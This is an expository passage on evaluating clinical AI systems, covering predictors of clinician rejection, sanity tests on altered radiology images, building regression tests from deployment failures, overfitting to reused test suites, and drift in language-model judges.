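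In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a system used daily at an academic medical centre, where clinicians could mark each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained a simple statistical model to predict rejection before the system answered, then tested it on 19 weeks of later feedback.

The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.72. This is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen rejected query as riskier than a randomly chosen accepted one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A version that used only the text of the query scored 0.62. A version that used only the clinician's profession, the department and the language model scored 0.715, almost as high as the full version.

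In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Some physicians complained of false information or missing details. A single pass rate would hide this difference, so a team should write test cases for each group of users and have members of that group judge some of the answers.

Language-model judges predicted rejection less well, but they received only the query and sometimes its context, so this result doesn't show how well they would grade answers.

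Rejection is also only a rough sign of failure. A clinician may reject a correct answer because it is too long, or accept a wrong one without noticing the mistake. Clinicians left feedback on 1.6% of interactions, and some groups, such as residents, used the system often but seldom rated it.

Neither study tested a system with a robustness suite before release and then tracked the same system in use. A hospital could do this by recording the failure rate its suite predicts for each entry in the specification, then comparing it with the rate in a random sample of real cases. Suppose the suite predicted failures in 1% of conversations about drug interactions and 2% of messages with typing errors, and the real rates were 4% and 2%. The tests for drug interactions would have been too easy, while the tests for typing errors would have been realistic.

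### Whether altered images predict failure at a new hospital

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise pancreatic cancer in CT scans. All the healthy scans came from one public dataset and all the cancer scans from another, made with a different manufacturer's scanners. A classifier could therefore label scans correctly by recognising their source.

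The researchers tested for this by removing the pancreas from the images. A classifier trained on the complete scans had scored 0.95 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and it still did very well without the pancreas. Another classifier, trained on images containing only scanner noise, scored 0.98. The classifiers could therefore rely on something other than cancer. All of them did much worse on scans of 116 patients from outside the development data.

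Failure on the altered images therefore correctly predicted the drop in performance on the external scans. But every classifier failed, so the study can't show whether passing such a test predicts success at a new hospital. The development data also had only 17 scans in each held-out test set, and the external scans used a different CT technique, which could explain part of the drop.

A stronger study would test perhaps 20 classifiers on altered images and then at several new hospitals. If the classifiers that lost most accuracy on simulated noise also lost most at hospitals with noisier scanners, a team could use the simulated test, which is easier to run, to predict losses at such hospitals. Until researchers have done this for a given task, a good result on altered images cannot replace testing on a new hospital's own scans.

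### Turning failures into new tests

Failures found after release show a team what its suite lacked. Normand and colleagues published 45 short case descriptions of their model's failures, and each could be the starting point for a new test, as the ramipril case shows.

The team first reruns the case several times, because a model may fail only occasionally. It then changes one detail at a time to find the cause. If the model approves a single 5 mg tablet but flags any dose made up of two tablets, the failure comes from combining tablets rather than from the drug.

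Next, the team writes many cases that test for the same cause of failure. If it repeated only the ramipril case, it could confirm that the developer had fixed ramipril, but the model might still make the same mistake with 20 other drugs. The team also needs control cases in which the patient does have an accidental duplicate, because otherwise a model that ignored all duplicates would pass.

Before adding the cases, the team should check that its oracle flags the original wrong answer and passes a corrected one. This is a small fault-injection test that uses a real error instead of a planted one. The team then files the cases under an entry in the specification, or creates a new entry if none fits.

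The new cases should stay in the suite after the repair, because a fix that seems obvious may not work, and a later update may undo one that does. Normand and colleagues had already stated in their model's instructions that duplicate prescriptions are often a deliberate way to reach a dose, but the model still made the mistake.

### Why a fixed suite loses value

Developers who see the same tests repeatedly will improve their scores on those tests faster than they improve the system, and this can happen without any cheating. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 100 cases each, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. By luck, the highest-scoring version will get about 95% on average. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it will overstate the chatbot's accuracy by about five percentage points.

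Mahmood and colleagues quote the FDA as discouraging "repeated use of test data" when companies evaluate diagnostic software. A team can keep part of its suite open for daily development and seal the rest until a version is ready for release. Once developers have studied the sealed cases to make repairs, those cases belong in the open part, and the team needs new sealed cases, which can come from recent failures and random samples of real use.

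Changing the suite makes scores harder to compare over time. If version 1 of the chatbot scored 94% on the old cases and version 2 scores 91% on the new ones, the chatbot may have become worse or the cases may have become harder. The team can find out which by running version 1 on the new cases.

Developers can also tune a system to its judge. Ghafouri notes that some already use judges' scores to train clinical agents. If a judge rarely detects omissions, training on its scores does little to make a system include every important fact, and the same judge will then give the system a good score. The team should use a different oracle for the final test, preferably with experts reading some of the outputs.

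The judge may change when its provider updates the model. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed checked whether a judge stayed consistent over time. A team can keep a fixed set of correct outputs and faulty copies, hidden from developers, and rerun the judge on it after every update. If paired discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the judge would be missing more failures or raising more false alarms, and a change in the chatbot's score might be due entirely to the judge.
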